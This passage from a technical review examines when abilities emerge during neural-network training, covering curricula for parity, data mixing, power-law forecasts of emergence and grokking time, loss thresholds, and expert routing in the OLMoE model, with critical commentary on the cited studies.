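Abbe and colleagues prove that with the curriculum, a two-layer network can learn any parity of a fixed number of bits in a number of steps roughly proportional to the input length *d*. In the proof, they train the first layer on biased inputs only and then the second layer on all the data. They use an unusual loss that corrects for unequal numbers of +1 and −1 labels, and the proof requires ρ to be at most about 1/√*d*.

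The matching negative result is that without the curriculum, a fully connected network of size about *d* needs more steps. This holds for parities of at least six bits when training uses limited gradients and added noise and ρ is very small. For example, if ρ is about *d*⁻⁴, unordered training needs at least about *d*² steps.

Together, the two results prove that order can matter, but the proof assumes extreme conditions. For *d* = 100, *d*⁻⁴ is one biased input in a hundred million. The negative result also requires batches of at least about 1/ρ² examples, which would be 10¹⁶ (ignoring constants and logarithms in both cases). It shows that unordered training is delayed, but doesn't rule out that it would eventually succeed.

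#### What happened in experiments

In experiments under more ordinary conditions, Abbe and colleagues trained all layers of a network with four hidden layers together, on 100-bit inputs with five relevant bits. In the biased inputs, on average one bit in 100 was −1. With unlimited fresh data, the number of training steps needed with the curriculum didn't depend on ρ, the fraction of biased inputs. Without the curriculum, training took more steps as biased inputs became rarer. When biased inputs were common, the curriculum gave little or no benefit, and at ρ = 0.5 it slowed learning.

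On a fixed dataset, the order of the examples could decide whether the network learned the parity. For some dataset sizes, both networks trained until they fitted the training data, but only the one with the curriculum did well on unseen inputs. This is better evidence that order can cause a transition than a comparison that stops both networks after the same number of steps, though the network without the curriculum might still have generalised much later, as in grokking. With a million examples, the network learned the parity from uniform inputs alone, so more data could replace the curriculum.

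### Targets that can be learned in steps

The curriculum did less for targets that combine several products. On the sum of a five-bit product and a weaker product of six other bits, it helped mainly with the five-bit part. To see which targets a network can learn gradually, consider two that depend on the same three bits:

*z*₁*z*₂*z*₃  and  *z*₁ + *z*₁*z*₂ + *z*₁*z*₂*z*₃.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, show that very wide two-layer networks can learn the second target, but not the first, from a number of examples proportional to *d*. In the second, bit 1 by itself correlates with the output. Once the network responds to bit 1, bit 2 starts to matter through the product *z*₁*z*₂, and then bit 3 through *z*₁*z*₂*z*₃. Each part the network learns creates the signal for the next, much as the weight matrix and attention do in the sparse-attention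 model.

A target has the merged-staircase property if its terms can be arranged so that each adds at most one new bit. The target *z*₁ + *z*₁*z*₂ + *z*₃*z*₄ lacks it because the last term adds two. In this setting, a target must have the property to be learned with about *d* examples. Nearly all targets that have it can be learned this way, and the exceptions are certain symmetric targets.

The leap of a target is the largest number of new bits that any term adds, when the terms are in the best possible order. In *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) conjecture that the training time is proportional, up to logarithms, to

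*d*^max(leap, 2).

For *d* = 100, a leap of three would therefore take about 100 times as long as a leap of one or two, if the constants were equal. They prove a version of this for two-layer networks learning a class of functions from normally distributed inputs, under further technical assumptions.

This explains what biased inputs do for parity. If we write each bit as its average μ plus a deviation *u*, the product of three bits is

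μ³ + μ²(*u*₁ + *u*₂ + *u*₃) + μ(*u*₁*u*₂ + *u*₁*u*₃ + *u*₂*u*₃) + *u*₁*u*₂*u*₃.

With uniform inputs, μ is zero and only the last term remains, so the network has to learn three bits at once (a leap of three). The curriculum works because biased inputs keep all the smaller terms present, which lets the network add one bit at a time.

A curriculum can therefore add less when the target already has a staircase. Yüksel and colleagues saw stages in their Markov-chain experiments without using a schedule, and still saw them after reversing the order of importance.

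### Training on several kinds of task at once

Developers can also change the mix of data without changing its order. In *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences of 120 inputs, each followed by the output of a hidden function. The model had to work out the function from the earlier pairs. The function could be a parity of two or three bits, a linear or quadratic formula, or one of two variations on a linear formula. The table shows the average number of training steps to leave the plateau for four of the six tasks.

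| Kinds of task trained together | Two-bit parity | Three-bit parity | Linear | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 1,000,000 | over 1,000,000 | 35,600 | 17,100 |
| 2 | 26,500 | 60,300 | 13,800 | 9,900 |
| 3 | 6,600 | 9,600 | 4,800 | 5,100 |
| 6 | 2,300 | 3,200 | 1,900 | 2,400 |

Kim and colleagues kept the batch size constant, so when a model trained on six tasks, each task supplied a sixth of the data. The model that left the plateau on the linear task after 1,900 steps had therefore seen less than 1% as many linear examples as the model trained on that task alone.

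This result is compatible with the experiments on factual recall, where less variety shortened the plateau. An extra person adds new facts to learn, whereas an extra task can offer another way to learn something the tasks have in common. Kim and colleagues tested for such a shared component by training a model on one task until it left the plateau, then switching to another. The second plateau was usually shorter, so learning one task first can bring forward the transition on another.

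It is still unknown what the tasks share. Starting from a model trained on a retrieval task that requires an induction head did not shorten the plateaus much, so induction heads, an obvious candidate, are probably not the main shared component. Task diversity also shortened plateaus in Mamba and Hyena, two architectures that don't use standard attention, so the shared component need not be an attention pattern. The effect isn't universal, since the other tasks did not shorten the plateaus of a task based on randomly generated formal languages, although that task shortened theirs.

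The size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline. In a separate experiment with an uneven mix of five tasks, a model trained only on the linear task left the plateau after 2,800 steps, compared with 2,000 in the mix. That speed-up of 1.4 times is much smaller than the roughly 19 times in the table, presumably because other settings differed. The parity result is more robust, because models trained on parity alone did not leave the plateau in either experiment. Mixing in other tasks may therefore produce a transition on parity that would not otherwise occur within any practical amount of training.

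### Too small a share of the data

The mix of data can also prevent a model from learning some of it. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) combined synthetic biographies with web text and varied the fraction *r* of biographies. A model with 70 million parameters, trained on 32 billion tokens with 320,000 biographies, recalled almost nothing for *r* up to 0.25 and improved steadily above 0.3. A model with 410 million parameters, trained with 1.28 million biographies, recalled almost nothing for *r* up to 0.3 but reached 80% accuracy at 0.4.

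These jumps are between separately trained models, not within a single run, but Gu and colleagues also measured how long the smaller model took to reach a given accuracy. The time was proportional to 1/*r* for *r* above 0.4, and grew much faster as *r* fell further. At *r* = 0.25, reaching 40% accuracy took more than twice as long as even an exponential curve fitted to the larger fractions predicted. At *r* = 0.2, the model still recalled almost nothing after training 16 times as long as before, although it had seen each biography about 3,000 times. In the factual-recall experiments, about 32 appearances were enough, but those models had no web text to learn.

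#### Competition for capacity

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by limited capacity rather than slow attention. A model that minimises its loss should use its capacity wherever this lowers the loss most. A given amount of capacity used for facts lowers the loss more if the facts appear more often. The gain from using more capacity for web text shrinks as the model learns more of the text. If facts are so rare that web text always offers the larger gain, the model does best by learning no facts. Facts become worth learning sooner for a larger model, because it has already learned more of the web text.

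If the loss on web text falls with model size *M* in proportion to *M*^(−β), this reasoning implies that the minimum frequency at which a fact is worth learning is proportional to

1/*M*^(β+1).

Gu and colleagues estimated β at 0.283 for their models, and this value predicts an exponent of 1.283. They measured an exponent of 1.152, so doubling the model size reduced the required frequency by a factor of about 2.2.

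The theory also implies that discarding some of the biographies could increase the number learned, because the remaining ones would appear more often. Gu and colleagues found this in a 410-million-parameter model. Accuracy was near zero with all 1.28 million biographies, rose to 37% when they kept half and 40% when they kept 56%, and fell back to near zero when they kept 62.5%. In an experiment with Wikipedia biographies, adding compact versions of the facts, 30% as long as the original data, multiplied the number learned by about 20.

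This theory describes models that have finished learning, so it can't predict how long a plateau will last. It does suggest a limit to what a data schedule can achieve. If the best use of capacity depends on the current mix, a model that learned facts early, when they made up more of the data, should gradually lose them once their share falls below the threshold. By the same reasoning, supplying the right attention patterns would not help below the threshold, even though it removed the plateau in the factual-recall experiments.

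### From small experiments to schedules for large models

Another option is to start with short sequences. In the solvable model of Zucchet and colleagues, cutting the sequence from 512 tokens to 64 shortens the wait in the earlier example from about 5,600 units of time to about 700. A calculation that is not in their paper shows that starting at 64 tokens and then switching to 512 still cuts the wait by almost seven-eighths. The switch lowers attention on the relevant token from 87% to 46% and raises the loss to about half its starting value, but the loss falls back to 20% of the starting value in fewer than 50 further units. In this model, though, lengthening a sequence only adds irrelevant tokens. Lengthening real text also changes what the model has to find, so the reduction could be much smaller.

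Zucchet and colleagues suggest training large language models on synthetic data early on, because the models don't retain the specific facts they see before the plateau ends. They also propose schedules that reduce diversity whenever performance on a task stops improving. Both proposals assume that plateaus on individual tasks persist within the mixture of tasks in natural text, which the researchers describe as speculation.

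Low-diversity data such as code may already play this part in large-scale training, but that is also only a conjecture. Code repeats the same names many times within a file, which could help attention patterns form early, but none of these experiments varied when a model saw code or how much it saw. Testing this would require runs that differ only in the timing of code, with enough checkpoints to measure when the relevant attention patterns form. Results from small models might not carry over to large ones, because the thresholds Gu and colleagues found imply that a mix can teach a small model nothing and still work well for a large one.

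## Forecasting the moment from the data and the training settings

Sequence length, repetition and the mix of data change how long a plateau lasts, so it might be possible to calculate before training starts when an ability will emerge. One way is to train many small models under different conditions, fit a formula to their emergence times, and use it to predict the time for the next run. Another is to look at related models, such as smaller ones that have not yet acquired the ability.

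### Power laws for full transformers

Zucchet and colleagues fitted formulas of this kind to full transformers trained with Adam. In their regression task, the model has to find one relevant token and apply a fixed matrix to it. They recorded how many steps a two-layer transformer with four heads needed for its loss to fall to 20% of the starting value:

steps = 0.76 · *d*^1.29 · *T*^0.80 · *B*^−0.80

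Here *d* is the dimension of the tokens, *T* the sequence length and *B* the number of copies of the relevant token. With *d* = 64, *T* = 256 and one copy, the formula gives about 13,700 steps. Doubling the sequence length multiplies the number of steps by 1.7, and doubling the dimension multiplies it by 2.4. In the solvable model the factors are 2.0 for length and 1.4 for dimension, so the theory correctly predicts that both delay the transition but not which matters more.

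For associative recall, which needs an induction head, they recorded the steps to 5% accuracy:

steps = 0.55 · (vocabulary size)^0.79 · (number of pairs)^2.25

Doubling the vocabulary multiplies the wait by about 1.7, while doubling the number of key-value pairs multiplies it by about 4.8. Zucchet and colleagues suggest explanations for both effects but did not test them. The exponent for pairs may be large because the model has to learn two sparse attention patterns together, each of which adds to the exponent. Vocabulary may matter less because residual connections, which carry information past a layer unchanged, already do most of the processing that depends on vocabulary size.

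They fitted both laws by taking logarithms, which turns a power law into a straight line, and minimising the squared errors. *R*², the share of the variation in the logarithm of the emergence time that the formula accounts for, was 0.995 for regression and 0.982 for recall. Even with values this high, errors can be sizeable when emergence times vary a lot. If the times were spread evenly over three powers of ten, an *R*² of 0.982 would mean a typical error of about 30%.

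These *R*² values also measure fit only on the runs that produced the formulas. Testing whether the formulas can forecast transitions requires runs that were not used in the fit, ideally with longer sequences or larger vocabularies. In the hardest regression settings, some transitions would have come only after training stopped at 50,000 steps. Leaving such runs out of a fit makes these settings look easier than they are.

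### The exponents change with the setting

Zucchet and colleagues repeated the regression experiment with different optimizers, architectures and versions of the task. The table compares some of the resulting laws with the one for the solvable model.

| Setting | Exponent of *d* | Exponent of *T* | Effect of doubling *T* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable model | 0.49 | 0.99 | 2.0 times the wait |
| Two layers, four heads, Adam | 1.29 | 0.80 | 1.7 times |
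| One layer, one head, Adam | 1.31 | 0.57 | 1.5 times |
| One layer, one head, plain gradient descent | 1.44 | 1.07 | 2.1 times |
| Relevant token always in the same position | 1.22 | 0.29 | 1.2 times |

The optimizer made the largest difference. On the hardest versions of the task, plain gradient descent took almost a hundred times as many steps as Adam, and the gap grew with sequence length.

In most experiments, the relevant token's position changed from sequence to sequence, and an extra feature marked the token as relevant. When the position was fixed, the plateau depended much less on sequence length, and removing the marker made almost no difference. The network had apparently learned to use the position instead of the marker. Someone who knew the length and dimension of the data but not which cue the network would use could therefore choose the wrong law.

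Depth had little effect. Doubling the number of attention heads lengthened the plateau by about 12%. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, however, more heads helped models learn synthetic tasks. Zucchet and colleagues did not tune the learning rate for each model size, which may explain the disagreement. Even the direction of an effect can differ between two sets of small experiments, so a law needs refitting for each new combination of task, architecture and optimizer.

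### A regression for grokking time

Few of these formulas have been tested on settings that were not used to fit them. Kataria (2026) ran such a test for grokking in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*. Kataria trained 384 networks with two hidden layers and no attention on addition modulo 113 or division modulo 97, one for each combination of task, width, share of the data used for training, learning rate and weight decay. Of these, 28 diverged, 297 reached 95% accuracy on unseen examples within 150,000 steps, and the other 59 did neither.

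For the 297 successful runs, the number of steps to 95% accuracy was roughly proportional to

(width)^−0.27 · (share of data)^−2.04 · (learning rate)^−0.50 · (weight decay)^−0.64.

Doubling the share of data used for training cuts the number of steps before grokking by a factor of about four, while doubling the network's width cuts it by a factor of only 1.2. Each step takes more computation in a wider network, so doubling the width more than triples the total computation needed to reach the transition.

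Kataria concludes that data has the largest effect. That is true per doubling, but the share of data can't double many times, because it can't exceed 100%. I calculated the last column of this table from the exponents to compare the effects over the ranges that Kataria tested.

| Setting | Range tested | Exponent and standard error | Speed-up across the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 128 to 512 | −0.27 ± 0.10 | 1.5 times |
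| Share of data | 30% to 97% | −2.04 ± 0.12 | 11 times |
| Learning rate | 0.001 to 0.03 | −0.50 ± 0.04 | 5.5 times |
| Weight decay | 0.1 to 3 | −0.64 ± 0.05 | 9 times |

Weight decay matters almost as much as data by this measure. The data exponent was similar for the two tasks and changed only from −2.15 to −1.88 as the accuracy criterion rose from 85% to 99%.

#### What the regression leaves unexplained

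The formula has an *R*² of 0.73, so it leaves 27% of the variation in log time unexplained. Adding the task and the interactions between settings, such as the weaker effect of weight decay when data is plentiful, raises *R*² to 0.82. Kataria attributes about 2% of the variation to random initial weights and about 13% to settings that the experiment did not vary. The explanation for the 13% is doubtful, because a setting that is the same in every run can't explain differences between runs. It seems more likely that a power law is only roughly the right shape.

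In an older permutation experiment by Power and colleagues, removing 1% of the training data delayed generalisation by 40–50%, whereas an exponent of −2.04 would predict a delay of less than 10%. The tasks and architectures differ, but grokking time probably rises much faster than Kataria's law predicts near the minimum data a network needs.

To test the formula with interactions, Kataria removed all runs with one value of a setting, refitted the formula to the rest, and predicted the runs left out. Depending on the setting, the typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6, and the worst tenth were wrong by a factor of at least 2.5 to 3.4. If the formula predicts 10,000 steps, the transition has about an even chance of coming between 6,700 and 15,000. This is accurate enough to choose a rough training budget, but not to decide when to watch a run closely.

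The prediction also assumes that the network will grok at all. Nearly all runs with a weight decay of 1 or more grokked, compared with fewer than 60% at 0.1. Kataria argues that below a weight decay of about 1, the network can remain in the memorising state however long it trains. The experiment can't establish this, because training stopped at 150,000 steps. More than half of the runs at 0.3 or below had grokked by then, and the others may have needed more time. The regression leaves out the 59 runs that didn't grok in time, which probably makes the effect of weight decay look weaker than it is, because many of the slowest runs had little weight decay.

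In *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for the Generalization Phase Transition in Grokking*, Kataria claims that the scaling law removes the need for pilot runs. But the law was fitted to 297 successful runs on two tasks with one architecture, and those served as pilot runs. A different task would require new runs or exponents derived from theory. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) derives a scaling law from theory for when memorisation gives way to generalisation in arithmetic tasks with a group structure.

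### Pretraining loss as a threshold

Researchers cannot fit a forecast to hundreds of runs of a large language model, but they can forecast its pretraining loss (the average loss over all its training text) quite accurately from model size and the amount of data. If an ability always appears at the same loss, they can use that forecast to predict when the ability will appear.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 datasets. On eight of these, performance improved smoothly as the loss fell. On the other four (two collections of exam questions and two versions of a set of maths word problems), models performed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve.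 The threshold was about the same for models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, although they reached it after different amounts of training.

This use of the loss differs from the alarm in Howe's experiment, which gave only 50 steps' notice. In that small model, the loss fell because the ability was appearing. In a large language model, one ability has little effect on the average loss over all text, so the loss can fall predictably before and after the ability appears.

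The threshold of 2.2 holds only for a particular body of text, tokenizer and architecture, because all of these affect the loss. More importantly, researchers can identify the threshold only after some model has crossed it. Du and colleagues accept that extrapolating from models whose loss is above the threshold can't reveal how models perform below it.

Later work has supported the threshold in a much smaller setting. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found that larger models learned recall from fewer training examples, but models of different sizes made the same transition at nearly the same loss. In one test, every model made the transition at a loss of about 0.065. In another, the smallest model made it at a loss about 0.02 higher than the rest.

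### Fine-tuning smaller models

Researchers can predict a threshold that no model has crossed by making the ability appear early. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuning on a task let weaker models perform above chance, and that using more examples let even weaker models do so. They measured how the threshold moved with the number of examples and used this to estimate where it would be without fine-tuning.

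They described performance at pretraining loss *L* as

performance = floor + slope · max(*E* − *L*, 0),

which is flat until the loss falls below the threshold *E* and then rises in a straight line. For a model fine-tuned on *n* examples, they assumed that

*E* = *k*(ln *n*)^*a* + *C*

and estimated *k*, *a* and *C* from many fine-tuned models. They then set *n* to the handful of examples that a prompt contains, which gives the threshold for a model that has only been prompted.

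Snell and colleagues used only checkpoints from a single training run of the 3-billion-parameter version of OpenLLaMA, an open language model, for the fit. They checked the predictions against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions, which did acquire the abilities. They tested four tasks: exam questions (MMLU), maths word problems (GSM8K), commonsense questions (CommonsenseQA) and judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA). On all four, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 nats of the true one.

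They also removed the most advanced checkpoints to see how early the prediction would have worked. It succeeded with models trained on less computation than the first model to show the ability: 4.3 times less for MMLU, 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for CoLA and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA. However, one of the GSM8K predictions within that range narrowly missed the 0.1-nat limit.

#### How good a margin of 0.1 nats is

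The loss falls slowly as models grow, so under the scaling law for LLaMA 2, an error of 0.1 nats corresponds to a model two to three times as large. Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for a harder task, a programming benchmark called APPS. None of the LLaMA 2 models, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters, could solve more than 0.2% of its problems. They predicted that the ability would appear at a loss 0.15 nats below that of the largest model. According to the same scaling law, that would take about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no larger LLaMA 2 model to check this forecast against.

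The four tests the researchers could check are stronger evidence than a fit to completed runs, because the predictions were made without using the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. However, the researchers compared several formulas on these same four tasks and this one generally worked best, so it could be less accurate on a new task. They also don't know why fine-tuning moves the threshold, so it's hard to tell when the method will fail. They expect it to work less well for abilities that combine many skills, and it may not transfer to different architectures or training methods.

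More recent methods are meant to get more information out of small models without fine-tuning them. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two. PassUntil measures very small probabilities of solving a problem, so a small model that almost always fails can still show a trend. rBridge (2026) weights a small model's loss using the reasoning that a much stronger model writes for the task, which brings the loss closer to what the task requires. Both are meant to predict a larger model's performance, and would need a forecast of its training curve to predict the step at which an ability will appear.

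### When the same settings give different outcomes

All these methods produce one number for a given set of conditions. Aoyama and Wilcox use the batch size, the context length and how often pairs of tokens occur together to predict when induction heads form. Their formula, which Howe used as a baseline, gives the same step for every seed, so it can't account for the spread across Howe's 30 runs.

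Training settings may be enough to forecast when induction heads form. Howe examined five Pythia runs with the same batch size and context length, and all five made the transition between the same two checkpoints, although the checkpoints were far enough apart that they could hide differences in timing. But Pythia models of the same size learned to copy a particular string at widely scattered points in training. Settings that determine the time of one transition fairly well can therefore fail to determine the time of a later one.

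The timing of grokking also varied between seeds in Kataria's runs. Across ten configurations with five seeds each, the typical standard deviation was 8% of the mean. Kataria gives 18% as the largest value, but one fast configuration in the results had 68%, and one of its five seeds failed to grok.

#### Success and failure

Some runs never acquire the ability. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They used 200 seeds for each model size, far more than usual. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one mostly right and the other mostly wrong.

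The share of successful runs rose gradually as the models grew, and some models succeeded with only three layers, or with only two heads per layer. The most common result jumped from failure to success at the size where successful runs began to outnumber failed ones. Someone who trained a single model at each size could mistake this for a size at which the ability suddenly becomes learnable.

They found the same split in a language model. They took Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights, and trained 80 copies on a mixture of news text and MMLU exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the data, most copies scored near zero because they didn't answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, the copies split into one group near zero and another at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 scored around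 that level or higher. Every copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached that level at 10%.

The overall training loss of the 80 copies varied smoothly around a single peak, while their loss on the exam questions split into clusters. This is a problem for using pretraining loss as a threshold, because no one could have told from an accurate forecast of the overall loss which copies would learn to answer. Du and colleagues concluded that models with equal loss perform equally, but they could not have seen this split because they compared models of different sizes and training lengths, not many seeds of the same model. Both findings may hold if the split occurs only near the threshold. Copies with two replaced layers may also behave differently from models trained from scratch.

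More training doesn't necessarily turn a failure into a success. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, using data that fit both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler wrong one. After 600,000 steps, most six-layer models applied the correct rule to nearly all test sentences, but some had settled on the wrong rule and scored 0%.

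#### Forecasting a distribution

A useful forecast must give the probability that the transition happens within the training budget, and a range of times if it does. An average can be misleading. If half the runs reach 100% accuracy and half stay at 0%, the average of 50% describes none of them. Averaging emergence times over the successful runs has a similar flaw, because it ignores the runs that had not transitioned when training stopped. Statisticians have methods that account for such runs, developed for medical trials that end before every patient has had the event under study. Kataria applied one to all 356 completed runs. The method ranked pairs of runs correctly 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

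Estimating the probability of success takes many runs. If 8 of 10 pilot runs succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 44% to 97%. With 64 successes in 80 runs, it is still about 70% to 88%. Researchers can train small transformers that many times, but nobody trains a frontier language model 80 times. Its developers would have to estimate the variation between runs from smaller models, although the share of successful runs changes with model size.

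### Abilities that nobody has specified

Each formula also depends on facts about the task that researchers set themselves in the synthetic experiments: how many tokens are irrelevant, how often the relevant one appears and how many attention patterns the solution requires. With ordinary text, nobody knows in advance which sparse pattern a new ability will require.

If the relevant context becomes ten times as long, the wait grows by a factor of about 6 under the law for the regression task, which requires the model to pick out one token. Under the law for associative recall, which requires two attention patterns, it grows by a factor of about 180. The two tasks differ in other ways too, but a forecaster who doesn't know which one a new ability resembles can't choose between these estimates.

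Fine-tuning avoids this problem because it doesn't require knowing the attention pattern. It does require a test for the ability and often a few hundred training examples. It can therefore predict when a model will solve an existing task, but it can't reveal an ability that nobody has thought to test.

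## Observation of a language model's training through its expert routing

Researchers could measure what happens inside a model on its own training data without needing a test for each ability. This is easier in language models that send each token through only part of the network, because researchers can record which part.

In an ordinary ("dense") transformer, every token passes through the same feed-forward network in each layer. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer has many smaller feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The router has one vector per expert and scores each expert by taking the dot product of its vector with the token's current representation. It turns the scores into weights with a softmax and sends the token to the experts with the largest weights. The layer adds up these experts' outputs, each multiplied by the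 expert's weight. An input's routing pathway is the sequence of experts chosen for it, layer by layer.

In *OLMoE*, Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) released a model of this kind with 6.9 billion parameters. Each of its 16 layers has 64 experts and sends each token to 8 of them, so only 1.3 billion parameters are active per token. They trained it on 5.1 trillion tokens, about 1.3 passes through the data, and published the data and a checkpoint for every 5,000 steps.

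OLMoE's routing settled early. Muennighoff and colleagues compared the eight experts chosen for each token at intermediate checkpoints with the eight chosen at the end of training. Random routing would give an overlap of 12.5%. The overlap was up to about 60% after 5,000 steps, depending on the layer, and up to about 80% after 40% of training. The first layer settled most slowly. *FLAME-MoE* (2025) also reports a sharp rise in overlap within the first few thousand steps, and *On DeepSeekMoE* (2025) found early settling in a model with 679 million parameters.

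The cause may be a feedback loop like the one between attention and the weight matrix. According to *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026), once experts differ even slightly, the router increasingly favours whichever expert does best on a token, and decisive routing in turn helps the experts specialise. OLMoE's public checkpoints start too late to show this phase. The first comes after 20 billion tokens, whereas the induction heads that Olsson and colleagues studied had formed by about 5 billion.

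### A claim of grokking in pretraining

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Where to find Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in ten OLMoE checkpoints between steps 5,000 and 1,100,000, spaced about 120,000 steps (500 billion tokens) apart. The study covered maths, code, commonsense questions and organic chemistry, with 10,000 training samples for each.

They counted a training sample as memorised once its average loss per token was below a threshold and within 0.05 nats of its final value, and remained so at all later checkpoints. They set the threshold separately for each domain so that 20–25% of the samples qualified before the last checkpoint.

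They briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it on the questions, because the raw checkpoints follow instructions poorly. They counted a question as solved once the model answered it correctly and got it wrong at most once afterwards. They then grouped training samples by when the model memorised them and test questions by when it solved them, and matched the groups one to one by similarity of meaning. The table shows four matched pairs in maths.

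| Training samples memorised at step | Matching questions solved at step | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 125,000 | 120,000 |
| 125,000 | 490,000 | 365,000 |
| 245,000 | 615,000 | 370,000 |
| 370,000 | 855,000 | 485,000 |

Li and colleagues call this local grokking. It happens at different times for different groups of data, and the model takes longer to generalise on the groups it memorises later.

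#### Whether the model had memorised anything

A low loss is weak evidence of memorisation here. In a robustness check on the chemistry data, the loss thresholds ranged from 1.5 to 2.0 nats. A loss of 2.0 nats means the model gives the correct token a geometric mean probability of about 14%, far below what it would give memorised text.

More than 99% of the samples counted as memorised at step 5,000 were probably also new to the model. OLMoE's dataset has about 4.06 trillion tokens in random order, and the model had read about 0.5% of them by that step and about 13% by step 125,000. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the loss can converge on text the model has not yet reached, and that this might count as generalisation in earlier research. If so, the delay in the table is between an easier kind of generalisation and a harder one.

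Another doubt is whether the commonsense samples were in OLMoE's training data. They come from *dolma v1 7 books*, a public collection that contains Project Gutenberg texts such as *Peter Pan*. Muennighoff and colleagues do not list any such collection among the model's training data, although the same books may appear in the web pages it was trained on.

The grouping method also exaggerates how suddenly accuracy rises. If a group contains only questions that the model starts to answer reliably at step 490,000, accuracy on that group must jump at that step, even if accuracy on the whole benchmark rises smoothly.

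The delays could partly be due to chance, because the table contains only training groups that the model memorised early. If there were one group of questions for each of the ten checkpoints and the pairing were random, all four delays would be positive about a quarter of the time. The two columns being in the same order is better evidence of a connection, since that would happen by chance only one time in 24.

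### Copying and grammar in smaller studies

An earlier claim of grokking in pretraining concerns a single skill, copying. In *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained dense models with 162 million parameters on 40 billion tokens. Each test input contained 50 sequences of random tokens followed by the first 12 tokens of one of those sequences, which the model had to complete. The training loss levelled off after 5 billion tokens, but copying accuracy stayed low until 10 billion and surged at 15 billion.

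Halving or doubling the batch size barely changed the number of steps models took to reach basic copying ability, roughly 38,000, even though it greatly changed how much text they had processed. A forecast made in tokens would therefore be wrong by a factor of two whenever the batch size doubled. A higher learning rate made the surge happen earlier, as did dropout, which randomly disables some attention connections during training.

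The comparison with grokking is loose because the model trains on natural text but is tested on random strings, so a low training loss doesn't show that it has already fitted the task. Part of the jump may come from the metric, which counts a copy as correct only if all six tokens are right. Schaeffer and colleagues argued the same about such metrics on other tasks.

Lv and colleagues also tracked how much context helped the models on ordinary text, using Olsson and colleagues' measure. The measure stabilised after about 4,000 steps, long before the models could reliably copy random strings. A developer who watched only this measure would have concluded that the models had finished learning to copy.

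A better way to separate fitting from generalisation is to check what text the model was trained on. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues did this in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026), using pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. For each pair, they identified the shortest phrase that contains the contrast and its relevant context, and checked whether it occurred in the training text. Generalisation to unseen phrases was delayed for five grammatical phenomena. The attention linking the critical word to its context was concentrated in a few heads, which fits the sparse-attention theory. Phrases that occur in the training text may also be easier for other reasons, such as having more common words.

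These studies show delays in pretraining, but they don't establish that the laws measured in small grokking experiments apply to pretraining. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that no study has yet shown that the quantitative results transfer directly to large-scale pretraining.

### Two measures of a pathway

Li and colleagues use two measures to argue that OLMoE's pathways continued to change after the loss on a sample had converged, and that these changes reflect generalisation.

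The first measure, pathway distance, compares how the model routes two inputs. Each input's route is written as a string. For each layer, the string lists the experts from largest to smallest routing weight, averaged over the input's tokens, until the listed experts account for 70% of the total. Commas separate experts in the same layer and hyphens separate layers, so "3,1-5-2" means experts 3 and 1, then 5, then 2. The distance is the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one string into the other. The distance between "3,1-5-2" and "3,1-7-2" is 1. The distance between "3,1-5-2" and "4-7-2" is 4, because two experts change and another is removed along with its comma.

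Because the distance counts character edits, it depends slightly on how the experts are numbered. Replacing expert 12 with expert 13 takes one edit, while replacing it with expert 40 takes two. Two inputs that use the same experts in a different order of importance also count as different.

The second measure, pathway consistency, follows one input through the layers. For each layer ℓ, it averages the router's expert vectors, weighted by how strongly the input uses each expert. It then takes the cosine similarity *c*ₗ between the averages for each layer and the next:

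*C* = 1 − average of (*c*ₗ / largest *c*ₗ).

*C* is 0.25 if the similarities are 0.6 and 0.3, and 0 if both are 0.6, so a higher *C* means more erratic routing. Li and colleagues say this when they define *C*, but in their results they treat a higher value as smoother routing and report that consistency rises as the model generalises. Either their results use a different formula or they interpret *C* backwards.

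Another weakness of the formula is that it divides by the largest similarity for the same input, so it measures how even the similarities are across layers but not how high they are. An input whose layers all have a similarity of 0.1 gets the same score as one whose layers all have 0.9.

#### How pathways changed

Within each domain, pathway distance rose at first and then fell after the model memorised the samples. It fell most steeply in the early layers, changed less in later layers, and increased in the last layer. This agrees with Muennighoff and colleagues' finding that the first layer is the slowest to settle.

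Li and colleagues describe the earliest pathways as nearly identical across inputs, which seems too strong. The average distance between pathways across all domains was between roughly 525 and 555 edits at every checkpoint, so it rose and fell by about 5%.

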